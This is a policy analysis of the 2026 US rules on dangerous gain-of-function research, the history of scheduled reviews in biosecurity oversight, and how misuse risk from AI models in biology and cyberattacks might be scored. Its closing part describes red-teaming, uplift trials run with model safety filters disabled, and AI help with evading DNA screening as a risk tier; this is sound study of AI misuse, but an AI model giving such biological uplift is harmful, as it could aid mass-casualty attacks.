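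Nobody found out how well the 2024 policy worked. It was due to take effect in May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and giving officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They took more than fourteen months. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that several experts immediately criticized the order's wording as vague and so broad that it could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits, though Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

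The pause that followed partly confirmed this worry. NIH stopped 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so specialists do not usually expect it to cause the kind of dangerous outbreak the order was meant to prevent. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies that people make against pathogens and did not work directly with the pathogens themselves. NIH stopped ten times as many projects as it had referred in the previous seven years, but given this mix, the total is poor evidence that the older system had missed dozens of dangerous experiments.

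### One proposal under the 2026 policy

The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July, as Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which the US government defines in two parts. The work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

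- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- producing or reconstituting an agent that is eradicated or extinct

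The work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system.

A second category, "potential" DGOF research, covers work that *could* produce one of these outcomes and consequences. Agencies may fund it only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it will not become the prohibited kind.

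Suppose a university team wants NIH money to study how an animal virus adapts to its host, and one planned experiment might widen the range of species the virus infects. Before applying, the principal investigator must decide whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) or potential DGOF research and attest to the answer in writing. Research is potential DGOF if relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

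When an investigator thinks an experiment might qualify, the investigator and the university's institutional review entity write an initial risk-benefit analysis. The entity's members must have relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. A designated university official certifies that the application is truthful, and it then goes to NIH.

If NIH is interested in funding the project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Unlike plans under the DURC policies, this plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place, rather than find a way to do the dangerous experiment safely. It must also add safeguards against an unexpected result, such as limits on access to the laboratory and its materials, better cybersecurity, and notice to journals before the team submits a paper.

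NIH sends both documents to the independent review body. This single body serves all federal agencies, and its members come from fields that include microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics and law enforcement. It should make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the materials, "to the extent practicable". The 90 days don't include the time the university needs to prepare the documents, so the whole process will take considerably longer. Agency heads may request an expedited review for a declared health or agricultural emergency, or for work critical to national security. An expedited review should take no more than 30 days.

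NIH then decides whether to fund the project. If it goes ahead, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan and that the plan is still adequate. NIH must approve any changes to the plan. If the virus behaves unexpectedly and the work might now meet the definition of DGOF research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify NIH and the university within 24 hours.

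For a violation, the investigator and the university can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science funding for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue those who obtain public money through false statements. An investigator can be punished for failing to recognize an unexpected DGOF result as well as for hiding one. Punishing a failure to recognize a result seems too harsh, since the rule depends on people reporting doubtful results early, and someone who recognizes a problem a month late has a strong reason to keep quiet.

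When an investigator attests that a project raises no concern, the university and NIH are both supposed to check, and the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of such attestations each year. Even at that maximum, a wrong attestation that the university and NIH missed would have a 75 percent chance of not being audited that year.

The risk-benefit analysis may be the least reliable step. Some researchers quoted by the Congressional Research Service doubt that it can settle whether the risks outweigh the benefits, because there is little data on laboratory accidents and the benefits lie in the future. GAO interviewed eight experts on this research. Four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses, and four disagreed. Seven agreed that it had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of them considered the advances only incremental. Other researchers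 reply that people in many fields assess risks with incomplete data, and that doing so is better than not assessing them. They are right, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement.

### The missing review body

Agencies had to establish the review body by 18 October 2026 and issue guidance to research institutions by 17 November, if the deadlines are counted from the date on the policy. Both fall eight days later if counted from its release, and the report in *Science* gave 26 October as the deadline for the review body. As of early December, the government does not appear to have announced the body's members or published the guidance, although a notice from a single agency would be easy to miss.

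NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the suspension will end only when the guidance and the review body both exist, and that staff can then process the paused projects under the new rules. The policy itself is inconsistent about the timing. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, and another gives departments 180 days to issue implementation guidance, a deadline that would fall in mid-January 2027. By then, some of the projects will have been idle for a year and a half, and for a laboratory that pays staff from a grant, a pause that long can have much the same effect as a refusal.

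Universities also have until January to set up their committees, appoint the responsible official and begin annual training. They may face a second change at about the same time, because NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the agency's biosafety guidelines from genetic engineering to all biohazards.

### Vague outcomes or evadable lists

The seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, although the government presents the new policy as a shift from listing agents to assessing risk. The new policy does drop the list of agents, and a "biological agent" is now any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a person, an animal, a plant or another living thing, or damage food, water or equipment.

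Dropping the list makes sense because a laboratory could avoid review by working on an unlisted relative of one of the fifteen agents, and no list can include an organism that does not exist yet. The new policy, for instance, counts the creation of "mirror organisms" as DGOF research. These would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Some scientists fear that they could threaten all life on Earth, while others think it too early for a ban. Wolinetz (2024) testified to the Senate that policy seldom moves as fast as science, so oversight needs flexible instruments.

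Case-by-case review creates uncertainty. Lipsitch said that agencies could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research altogether. She also points out, according to 虎嗅网, that researchers often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it.

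According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather see money go to safer facilities and training. The US government replies that the policy turns several complex and subjective policies into "a single, clear standard" and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

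This single standard is unclear. Almost any pathogen now qualifies, and ordinary research on drug resistance could fit the third outcome, so whether a project is covered depends almost entirely on the test of societal consequences. That test is based on what *could* happen, with no threshold for how likely it must be. Under a footnote, the benefits of medical research "should be weighed" against the harm, so it is uncertain whether a project with large benefits falls outside the definition, or falls within it and is prohibited anyway. For example, a drug-resistant strain of tuberculosis could in principle burden a health system for years, so a cautious official might stop the research, while another might let it continue because the disease spreads slowly.

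Before the policy existed, the Congressional Research Service wrote that a broad definition catches harmless research, a narrow one may achieve little, and researchers may find ways around either. The government could combine a definition with a list. It could keep the outcomes in its definition and publish worked examples of projects that fall inside, outside and on the border, with the reasons for each decision. It could also name some agents that always require review, as long as nobody treats the others as exempt. The standard terms that GAO requested in 2023 would have been a start, and the agencies' guidance is the obvious place for them now.

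### Funders who review their own grants

Under the 2017 framework, the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether it needed a higher-level review, and the agency's parent department carried out that review. Critics saw an obvious conflict of interest, since an institute that has spent years building up a field has reasons to judge its experiments favorably. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that under the new policy funders would no longer evaluate their own projects.

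There is a case for leaving review with the funder. Its staff know the science and see a proposal early, when it is easy to change. The health department has also argued that confidential review lets people criticize a proposal candidly and protects ideas that competitors could take. Each further layer of review adds delay and expense, and research institutions already complain about the number of overlapping policies. In a small field, a strict rule against conflicts of interest can exclude the people who best understand an experiment.

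These arguments are reasons to ask the funder's staff for advice, but not to give the funder the final decision. The new policy changes less here than Bhattacharya's remark implies, because federal funding agencies set up the review body and it only makes recommendations. According to the policy's summary table, an agency may fund potential DGOF research "following review and recommendation". That phrase could mean that the recommendation must be favourable, or only that there must be one.

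Others have proposed a body with more power. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) advocated a separate authority for the life sciences. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full Senate that September, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board and bar agencies from funding high-risk research that the board had voted against. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, supports the bill and calls for board members free of agency bias and private financial interests.

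A board with a veto would settle who decides, but its mistakes would be harder to correct. The body in the 2026 policy improves on its predecessor because it must publish its members' names and report publicly on its recommendations every year. If those reports also recorded what the agency did in each case, they would show how often a funder had overruled its reviewers and give Congress better evidence on whether a veto is necessary.

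### Private money and computer designs

American policy on pathogen research has depended on who funds the work, although funding does not affect how dangerous a pathogen is. In 2022 Boston University officials said that a controversial study there fell outside the federal rules because the government had not funded it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

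The 2026 policy only partly closes this gap. An institution that receives any federal life-science money must now evaluate all its life-science research, however it is funded, and report potential and actual DGOF projects to its main federal funder every year. A university in Boston University's position would therefore have to disclose such a study. Companies and institutes that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. Failure to do so may affect their eligibility for future funding, but a company that never intends to apply can ignore that risk.

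The main defence of the exemption is legal. The president can attach conditions to federal grants, but the policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require a new statute. The Congressional Research Service also notes that further rules could add to costs, slow innovation, and drive research to countries with weaker oversight. But a rule that covers only federal grants creates the same incentive inside the country, because it makes private funding the easier route. The experts who praised the 2024 policy wanted Congress to apply its rules for enhanced pandemic pathogens to everyone. Their case is strong for that small and most dangerous group, because few companies do such work and few would bear the cost. The case for extending the rules to everyone is much weaker for the broad category in the 2026 policy, because it could expose ordinary drug development to criminal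 or civil penalties before anyone knows what the definition means.

The policy also largely exempts computational design work, even when the government pays for it, until someone proposes to make what was designed. An interagency group is to monitor the field. As early as 2022, the advisory board discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. The experts who wrote about the 2024 policy wanted rules for such tools, including artificial intelligence.

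A computer model cannot infect anyone, and some scientists recommend modelling as a safer alternative to gain-of-function experiments, so restricting it might push researchers back to the laboratory. This is a good reason not to ban modelling, but it does not address the risk from publishing the results. The policy lists an "information hazard" among the possible negative consequences for society, and laboratories that the policy does not cover would have access to any design that a federally funded team published. A narrower rule could keep the exemption for modelling and require a review only before a team releases a design, if building it would count as DGOF research.

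## Scheduled reviews in life-science oversight

The White House has promised to review the July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research at least every four years. This is a scheduled review, which falls due on a set date, unlike a triggered review, which follows an event such as an accident or a new discovery. Tucker asked for periodic reassessment without naming an interval, but other parts of life-science oversight have had fixed intervals for decades, so there is a record of what officials do when a review falls due.

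### The parts of a scheduled review

Anyone who sets up a scheduled review has to decide who will conduct it, what they will re-examine, how often, on what evidence, and what happens if they reach no decision. People mostly argue about how often to hold reviews. They give less attention to the default when there is no decision, although it often determines the outcome, because reviewers who cannot agree leave the existing arrangement in place.

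A review can also cover less than it appears to. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee examines research on live smallpox virus every year, for example, but it has no power to decide whether the virus should be destroyed.

| Case | What reviewers re-examine | Interval | Evidence and reviewers | If they reach no decision | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent list | Which pathogens and toxins need special security | At least every two years, by law | Scientific literature and public comments; federal experts advise and two departments decide | The old list stays in force | Four revisions since 2005, all late |
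| NIH guidelines on genetic engineering | Safety precautions and exemptions | No fixed cycle; an advisory committee took up proposals at regular meetings | Experiments and laboratory experience; NIH decides | The old rules stay in force | Loosened repeatedly after 1976; replacement proposed in August 2026 |
| Smallpox virus | Research on the live virus and, separately, whether to destroy it | Every year for research; no fixed date for destruction | Reports from two laboratories; a WHO committee advises and the World Health Assembly decides | The stocks remain | Research reviews held regularly; destruction deferred repeatedly |
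| Biological Weapons Convention | How the treaty is working, including new science | About five years | Papers from governments; member states decide by consensus | The treaty continues unchanged | Nine conferences since 1980; one suspended, one postponed |
| US research policy of 2024 | The policy and, optionally, its guidance | Four years; two for the guidance | New science and practical problems; the White House science office decides | The policy stays in force | Replaced before any review fell due |
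| US research policy of 2026 | The policy | Four years | New science and practical problems; the White House science office decides | The policy stays in force | First review due by July 2030 |

### The select agent list

Laboratories that hold a select agent must register with the government, secure their premises and submit their staff to background checks. The health department lists agents that threaten people and acts through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agriculture department lists those that threaten animals and plants and acts through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Some agents are on both lists.

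A 2002 law tells both departments to review and republish their lists at least every two years. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2008), one of a series of rules under that title, dates the list it replaced to March 2005. If each two-year period runs from the last published revision, the dates compare as follows:

| Due | Published | Delay | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
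| March 2007 | October 2008 | 1 year 7 months | Health department added and removed nothing; agriculture department gave up ten shared agents and revised its plant list |
| October 2010 | October 2012 | 2 years | Health department added 3 agents, removed or excluded 13, and put 11 in a new top tier |
| October 2014 | January 2017 | 2 years 3 months | Health department shelved its proposed removals |
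| January 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years 11 months | The departments removed 5 agents and moved Nipah virus to the top tier |
| December 2026 | Apparently not yet proposed | | |

On average, the revisions came about five years apart. The law requires republication as well as review, and laboratories have to obey the published list regardless of what officials have concluded internally, so starting or even finishing a review on time is not enough. CDC completed the review behind the 2008 revision in February 2007, just within two years of the previous list, but took another twenty months to publish the result. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) says the latest review began within two years of the previous one, but the first public notice appeared in March 2020, more than three years after the last revision. Covid may explain much of the delay after that, but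 the notice was already fourteen months late.

In the 2008 revision, reviewers reached different but reasonable decisions about the same agents because they were asked to protect different things. The agriculture department stopped regulating ten of the twenty agents it shared with CDC, including the botulinum toxins, because it thought they would make poor weapons against livestock. CDC kept all ten because they could kill people.

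The 2012 revision was the most extensive, but its largest change, a top tier for the most dangerous agents with stricter checks on staff, came from a 2010 executive order rather than the review. The order required the health department to identify those agents. The timeline in *Regulation of Select Agents and Toxins in the U.S.* (Bane, 2015) places it after the FBI's 2008 report on the anthrax letters and a 2009 executive order, also on laboratory security.

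The same revision added the SARS virus, nine years after the outbreak. CDC had proposed this in 2009, but all ten comments it received were opposed, mainly because commenters thought registration would drive expert researchers away from important work. In the next round, three commenters supported the addition, and CDC agreed. CDC (2012) cited the virus's severity, the lack of vaccines and proven treatments, and the likelihood that few people were immune because the virus no longer seemed to circulate, all of which had been true in 2009. At least thirteen people had also caught SARS through laboratory accidents, seven of them contacts of infected laboratory workers.

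Removing an agent can take even longer. *Brucella* bacteria mainly infect livestock. The American military made one species into a weapon in the 1950s, but the disease kills only 1 to 2 percent of untreated patients, responds to antibiotics and rarely passes between people. CDC asked in February 2015 whether to remove three species and proposed doing so in January 2016. A year later, it decided "not to finalize the proposed changes" (CDC, 2017). It referred to expert advice and public comments but did not explain what had changed its mind. It asked the same question in 2020, made the same proposal in January 2024, and removed the bacteria in January 2025.

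Researchers who wanted to develop better vaccines for cattle and bison had to meet security rules designed for potential weapons. CDC (2024) reports that 286 of the 335 comments on the 2020 notice supported removing the cattle species of *Brucella* from the list for this reason. Four commenters wanted to keep all three species listed. One of them pointed out that clinical laboratories reported *Brucella* infections among their staff more often than any other infection. That risk justifies laboratory safety rules, which still apply, but it is a poor reason to treat the bacteria as likely weapons.

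Congress may have helped to break the deadlock in 2018, when it told the agriculture department to consider whether listing an agent would do more harm to research than the agent's risk justified. The two departments also separated the list changes from their other proposals. In 2017 they had approved new laboratory safety rules and shelved the list changes. In December 2024 they approved the list changes, and CDC's final rule left the other proposals for a separate rule. Combining the two had probably delayed the list changes, since commenters mostly supported the removals but objected to many of the other proposals.

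CDC can act much faster when it wants to add an agent to its list. In September 2016, between scheduled revisions, it listed a bacterium that causes an anthrax-like disease. In November 2021 it added, with immediate effect, Covid viruses modified to carry genes that make the SARS virus more harmful (CDC, 2021). It took comments afterwards and issued a final rule in 2023.

The departments could in principle remove agents just as quickly. When a commenter asked for a quick way to drop a newly detected agent that turned out to be widespread and impossible to eradicate, APHIS replied in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2008) that existing law already allowed this for good cause. But both of CDC's interim changes added agents. A new virus creates pressure to act in a way that finding a listed agent less dangerous than people thought does not. The schedule therefore matters most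 for removals, because without it officials might never make them.

A minor drawback of frequent republication is clerical error. In 2008 CDC accidentally left the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus off the list and restored it two weeks later in a correction. In 2024 the agriculture department forgot to propose the change for Nipah virus and added it to the final rule.

### The NIH guidelines after 1976

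The NIH guidelines on genetic engineering loosened much faster. When NIH issued them in 1976, nobody had good evidence about whether engineered bacteria could cause disease. The guidelines therefore banned some experiments and required others to be done in secure laboratories, often with weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab.

Scientists then tested whether the fears behind the rules were justified. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in gut bacteria concluded that researchers could not accidentally turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic pathogen. NIH researchers led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested a worst case. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave mice the living bacteria by mouth and by injection, but the mice did not become infected.

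NIH relaxed the guidelines at the beginning of 1979, again in 1980, and more broadly in 1982. Its advisory committee met several times a year, so it could consider a proposed change soon after there was evidence for it. In 1982 the committee also considered making the guidelines voluntary, but it kept them compulsory for institutions that received NIH funding, so oversight continued even as particular precautions were relaxed.

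Most of the evidence concerned one weakened strain, and no one had looked for illness systematically, which made the absence of reported illness weaker evidence of safety. Many of the people who judged the evidence also wanted to do the experiments. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, responded to this concern by enlarging the committee and adding more members from outside the field. Decades of routine genetic engineering have since supported the decision to relax the rules, though the people who made it could not have known this would happen.

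NIH has proposed replacing the guidelines, though no scheduled review prompted this. The agency announced the effort in September 2025, held six regional listening sessions, and published a draft on 19 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. The draft covers natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered organisms. According to NIH, it would remove "red tape for low-risk research". The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

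The extension makes sense because a natural pathogen can be far more dangerous than a harmless bacterium with an extra gene. In the earlier revisions, the committee kept adjusting the precautions for genetic engineering, but its task gave it little reason to ask whether genetic engineering was the right thing to regulate. The draft also proposes a centre to analyse data on laboratory incidents, as CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* notes. This would give future reviewers better evidence than their predecessors had in the 1970s.

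### Smallpox virus

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories still officially hold the live virus: the CDC in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state centre near Novosibirsk. WHO's member states agree in principle that both should destroy their stocks, but they have never agreed on when.

Target dates for destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus, at the end of 1993 and in June 1995, passed without action. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, set a new date of 30 June 1999. Shortly before that date, it allowed the laboratories holding the virus to keep it until 2002 at the latest, so that they could develop drugs and better vaccines. It also asked for a new committee to oversee the research. In 2002 it extended the permission without setting another end date. It considered the question again in 2011 and 2014 and put off the decision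 both times.

Under the World Health Assembly's 1999 resolution, permission to keep the smallpox virus would have run out unless the Assembly acted. The 2002 extension lets the laboratories keep the virus until the Assembly agrees on a date for destroying it, so they now keep it if the Assembly is deadlocked.

The committee has met regularly since 1999. It reviews the two laboratories' work and their proposals for further research, and advises WHO on whether any research still requires the live virus. WHO teams also inspect the laboratories, normally every two years. These reviews have left fewer reasons to keep the virus. By 2013 most committee members thought researchers no longer needed it for diagnostic tests or vaccines, but still needed it to develop antiviral drugs.

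Two events have complicated the decision on whether to destroy the official smallpox stocks. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of the virus outside those stocks, in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Canadian scientists later built the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA and published the work in 2018. If someone could rebuild smallpox in the same way, destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. The horsepox work also weakens the argument that destruction is irreversible, since a government that urgently needed smallpox virus could make it again.

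### Treaty review conferences

The Biological Weapons Convention required one conference, five years after it came into force, to review how it was working and take account of new science. Member states have since chosen to hold another roughly every five years, and these have been much more punctual than reviews of the select agent list. They met in 1980, 1986, 1991, 1996, 2001, 2006, 2011, 2016 and 2022. The pandemic delayed the 2022 conference by a year, and the next is due in 2027.

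The review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention have had uneven results. In 1986 governments agreed to exchange information every year on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but for decades fewer than half of them did so. In 1991 they asked experts to study ways of verifying compliance, which led to negotiations on an inspection system. The 2006 conference created the treaty's small support unit. In 2016 delegates agreed on little beyond meeting again the following year, and in 2022 they set up a working group, which is still negotiating a science mechanism.

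Regular meetings could not make up for political disagreement. An anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the United States publicly raised its suspicions during the 1980 conference. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the conference had no means of investigating. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted that the military had been responsible.

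An alarming event can make a subject more urgent without making governments more willing to accept the same solution. The 2001 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention opened a few weeks after the anthrax letters, when concern about biological weapons was very high. But the United States had rejected the draft inspection system that July, and on the last day of the conference it proposed ending the negotiations for good. The delegates suspended the conference for a year.

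Still, the conferences have kept the treaty's prohibition up to date without changing its text. Member states have repeatedly declared that it covers new techniques, so no government can easily argue that a weapon made by genetic engineering falls outside it. This benefit of regular review is also one of the few results that governments with opposing views on inspection can all support.

### The four-year clauses

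The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (May 2024) required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to review the policy at least every four years, together with the agencies concerned, and to update it as necessary. The review was to consider the benefits of research as well as the risks. Under the same policy, the office "may" review the accompanying guidance and its lists of agents "at least every two years". "At least" suggests a minimum, but "may" made these reviews optional.

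Giving the guidance a shorter review interval made some sense, because it contained the details most likely to go out of date and officials could change it without reopening the whole policy. But if two years was the right interval for those details, the review should have been compulsory.

The first review of the 2024 policy would have been due in May 2028, but President Trump ordered the policy replaced the day before it took effect. The White House may have had good reasons to want stricter rules, but it could not have had evidence that the 2024 rules had failed in practice.

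The 2026 policy keeps the four-year limit, so its first review is due by July 2030. It sets no separate interval for the guidance. Reviewers should consider new risks from scientific advances and any difficulties in carrying out the policy. They will probably have more information than their predecessors, because the US government requires funding agencies to report every year on the projects the independent body has reviewed and to recommend changes to the process. There should be several of these reports by 2030.

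Neither version requires the office to publish its findings or specifies what happens if it misses the date. It would therefore be hard to tell whether the office had skipped the review or had done it carefully and decided to change nothing. The government could easily fix this by publishing a short statement of what the reviewers considered and why they kept or changed each main provision.

American research policy has never changed because a scheduled review came due. The bird flu experiments preceded the 2012 rules, laboratory accidents contributed to the 2014 funding pause, and the pandemic shaped the argument for the 2024 policy. A four-year limit is unlikely to be what makes officials respond to the next alarming experiment, but it would be useful in a quiet period, when they have time to ask whether a rule is stopping harmless research.

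### Prudence or drift

There are good reasons to put off some decisions. Destroying the smallpox stocks in 1999 would have been hard to reverse, and no country had a licensed drug for the disease at the time. Research on the live virus helped lead to two drugs and a newer vaccine, which American regulators had approved by 2021. A forced vote might also have split WHO, and a government that lost the vote could have kept its stock anyway.

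Keeping the smallpox virus also carries risks, because every year someone could release it from a laboratory by accident or steal it. The last person to die of smallpox, a medical photographer named Janet Parker, caught it in 1978 in a building in Birmingham, England, that contained a smallpox laboratory. Critics of retention add that researchers can always think of another useful experiment, so a committee that asks only whether more research would help will never find a reason to destroy the virus.

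The critics' case has become stronger since the drugs were approved, but it is not conclusive. A virus can become resistant to a drug, and no one has been able to test either drug on people with smallpox. In trials reported in 2024, one of them, tecovirimat, did not speed recovery from mpox, a related disease. This is a good argument for developing another drug, but it does not justify keeping the virus indefinitely. The Assembly could tie its permission to particular experiments and an end date, as it did in 1999.

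Whether a deferral is prudent depends on what the reviewers are waiting for. In 2008 some commenters wanted the agriculture department's APHIS to stop regulating a bacterium that attacks rice. The agency kept it on the list until it had better evidence about the consequences and a quick test that could tell the two varieties apart. Later reviewers could check whether those conditions had been met. When CDC shelved the removal of *Brucella* in 2017, it let the decision drift. It set no such condition, saying only that it might make changes "at a future time", and proposed the same removals seven years later for largely the same reasons.

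An expiry date can prevent drift because a measure lapses if officials do nothing. The 2024 research policy let a department head suspend the review process for urgent research in an emergency, but the waiver lapsed after 180 days unless renewed. This works well for an exception, because the normal safeguards return if officials forget to act. An expiry date would be dangerous for the select agent list, where a missed deadline would leave anthrax and Ebola virus without special security. For such a list, it is better to keep the old rules in force but require the department to publish its reasons for each overdue decision, the evidence it is waiting for, and a new date.

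## Scoring AI systems with the same criteria

An assessor applying Tucker's criteria to artificial intelligence has to decide what to rate, because a single score for all of AI would be useless. Writing a fraudulent email with a chatbot takes no skill, but growing a virus on a chatbot's advice still takes a good deal. The possible harm ranges from a nuisance to a pandemic. Some models are free to download, while developers keep others private. AI would be rated high risk if the assessor scored the worst case on each criterion and low risk if they scored the typical case, but neither rating would help a policymaker decide what to do.

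In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) rate capabilities separately, placing ten uses of AI in biology in risk tiers from low to high. Routine data analysis is low, while rewriting a gene sequence so that a DNA supplier's screening misses it is high. The tier can change with circumstances. For example, protein design is moderate by itself, but the risk rises if the user can also have the DNA made. Chan and colleagues present the tiers as a rough guide for governance, not as validated scores.

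Access matters as much as capability. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. Chan and colleagues point out that it can no longer enforce any of these safeguards once it publishes the weights. Assessors should therefore rate each capability together with a mode of access, such as help with biology from a closed model.

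### Two illustrative ratings

The ratings below are this report's own illustration, made without an expert panel. They cover two cases, both involving a small group with no state behind it, because Tucker gave states and terrorists a single set of ratings, which hid large differences between them. In the first case, the group pays for ordinary access to a closed frontier model and asks it for help with biology. In the second, the group downloads an open-weight model, here Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and uses it for cyberattacks. For the five governability criteria, a high rating means the technology is easier to control.

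| Criterion | Help with biology, closed model | Cyberattack ability, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of misuse | Medium: strong help with planning, little proven help at the laboratory bench | Medium: the model can do expert-level tasks, but there is little evidence on how much it helps unskilled people |
| Accessibility | Medium: cheap and on open sale, but the developer can refuse requests and close accounts | High: anyone can download it and rent hardware to run it |
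| Magnitude of harm | High: a contagious pathogen could kill very large numbers of people | Medium: heavy economic damage and disruption, probably with far fewer deaths |
| Imminence | Medium: the advice is available now, but a novice would probably still fail in the laboratory | High: a group could use it today |
| Misuse risk, average | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| **Misuse risk, overall** | **Medium** | **High** |
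| Embodiment | Medium: information, but it stays on the developer's servers | Low: a file that anyone can copy |
| Maturity | Medium: on general sale | Medium: on general release |
| Convergence | Medium: involves both AI developers and biologists | High: almost entirely within computing |
| Rate of advance | Low: new models every few months | Low: new models every few months |
| International diffusion | High: a few companies lead, most of them American | Low: copies all over the world |
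| Governability, average | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| **Governability, overall** | **High** | **Low** |

The cyber case has a higher average rating for misuse risk, but a successful biological attack could kill far more people. The separate ratings are therefore a better guide than the average.

Neither governability average determines the overall level, since Tucker's team gave different levels to technologies with these same averages. The overall levels here depend on whether anyone still controls the supply. The developer of a closed model does, but no one controls the supply of a model once thousands of people have downloaded its file.

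Another assessor could reasonably set several of these ratings one level higher or lower. Ease of misuse in biology is probably the most disputed rating, and it is also the one researchers have tested most thoroughly.

### From expert opinion to measurement

Tucker's assessors had to estimate how much skill a technology required, but researchers can give an AI model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes three stages of evidence on whether people are likely to use a given system for a given harmful purpose.

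The first stage, *plausibility*, is about whether the system can do the harmful task. Testers can check this before release by red-teaming, which means acting as attackers and trying to get the system to do the task. A single success shows that the task is possible, but failure proves much less, because a better prompt, further training or an outside tool might bring out an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, which counts a model as able to do the task if it comes close.

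At the *performance* stage, researchers measure how well, reliably and cheaply the system does the task, compared with whatever else the person could use. Goldstein and Sastry use a 2023 exercise at MIT to show why the comparison is needed. Students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result alarmed policymakers, but nobody had checked whether students with a search engine would have done as well.

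*Observed use* covers who uses the system, what they do with it and how often. Companies can monitor their own services, while journalists and other investigators have to look for misuse of open-weight models from the outside. This evidence can correct earlier assumptions. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

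The first two stages can replace much of the guesswork about ease of misuse and imminence. Tucker left out intent because there was too little evidence about it, but observed use supplies some. None of the stages measures the magnitude of harm. Georgetown University's CSET notes in a summary that the framework covers likelihood and leaves severity to other research, so experts still have to judge how many people an attack could kill.

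In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, puts the number of cases at five. These reports are poor evidence of how common such use is, because the company can count only the cases it noticed, and work that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose. They are more informative about who the users were, because these were scientists, while most uplift trials recruit novices.

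### What the biology trials found

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. The result reflects the model's knowledge, but doesn't show what a beginner could do with its advice.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off, and the other had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.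 The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease.

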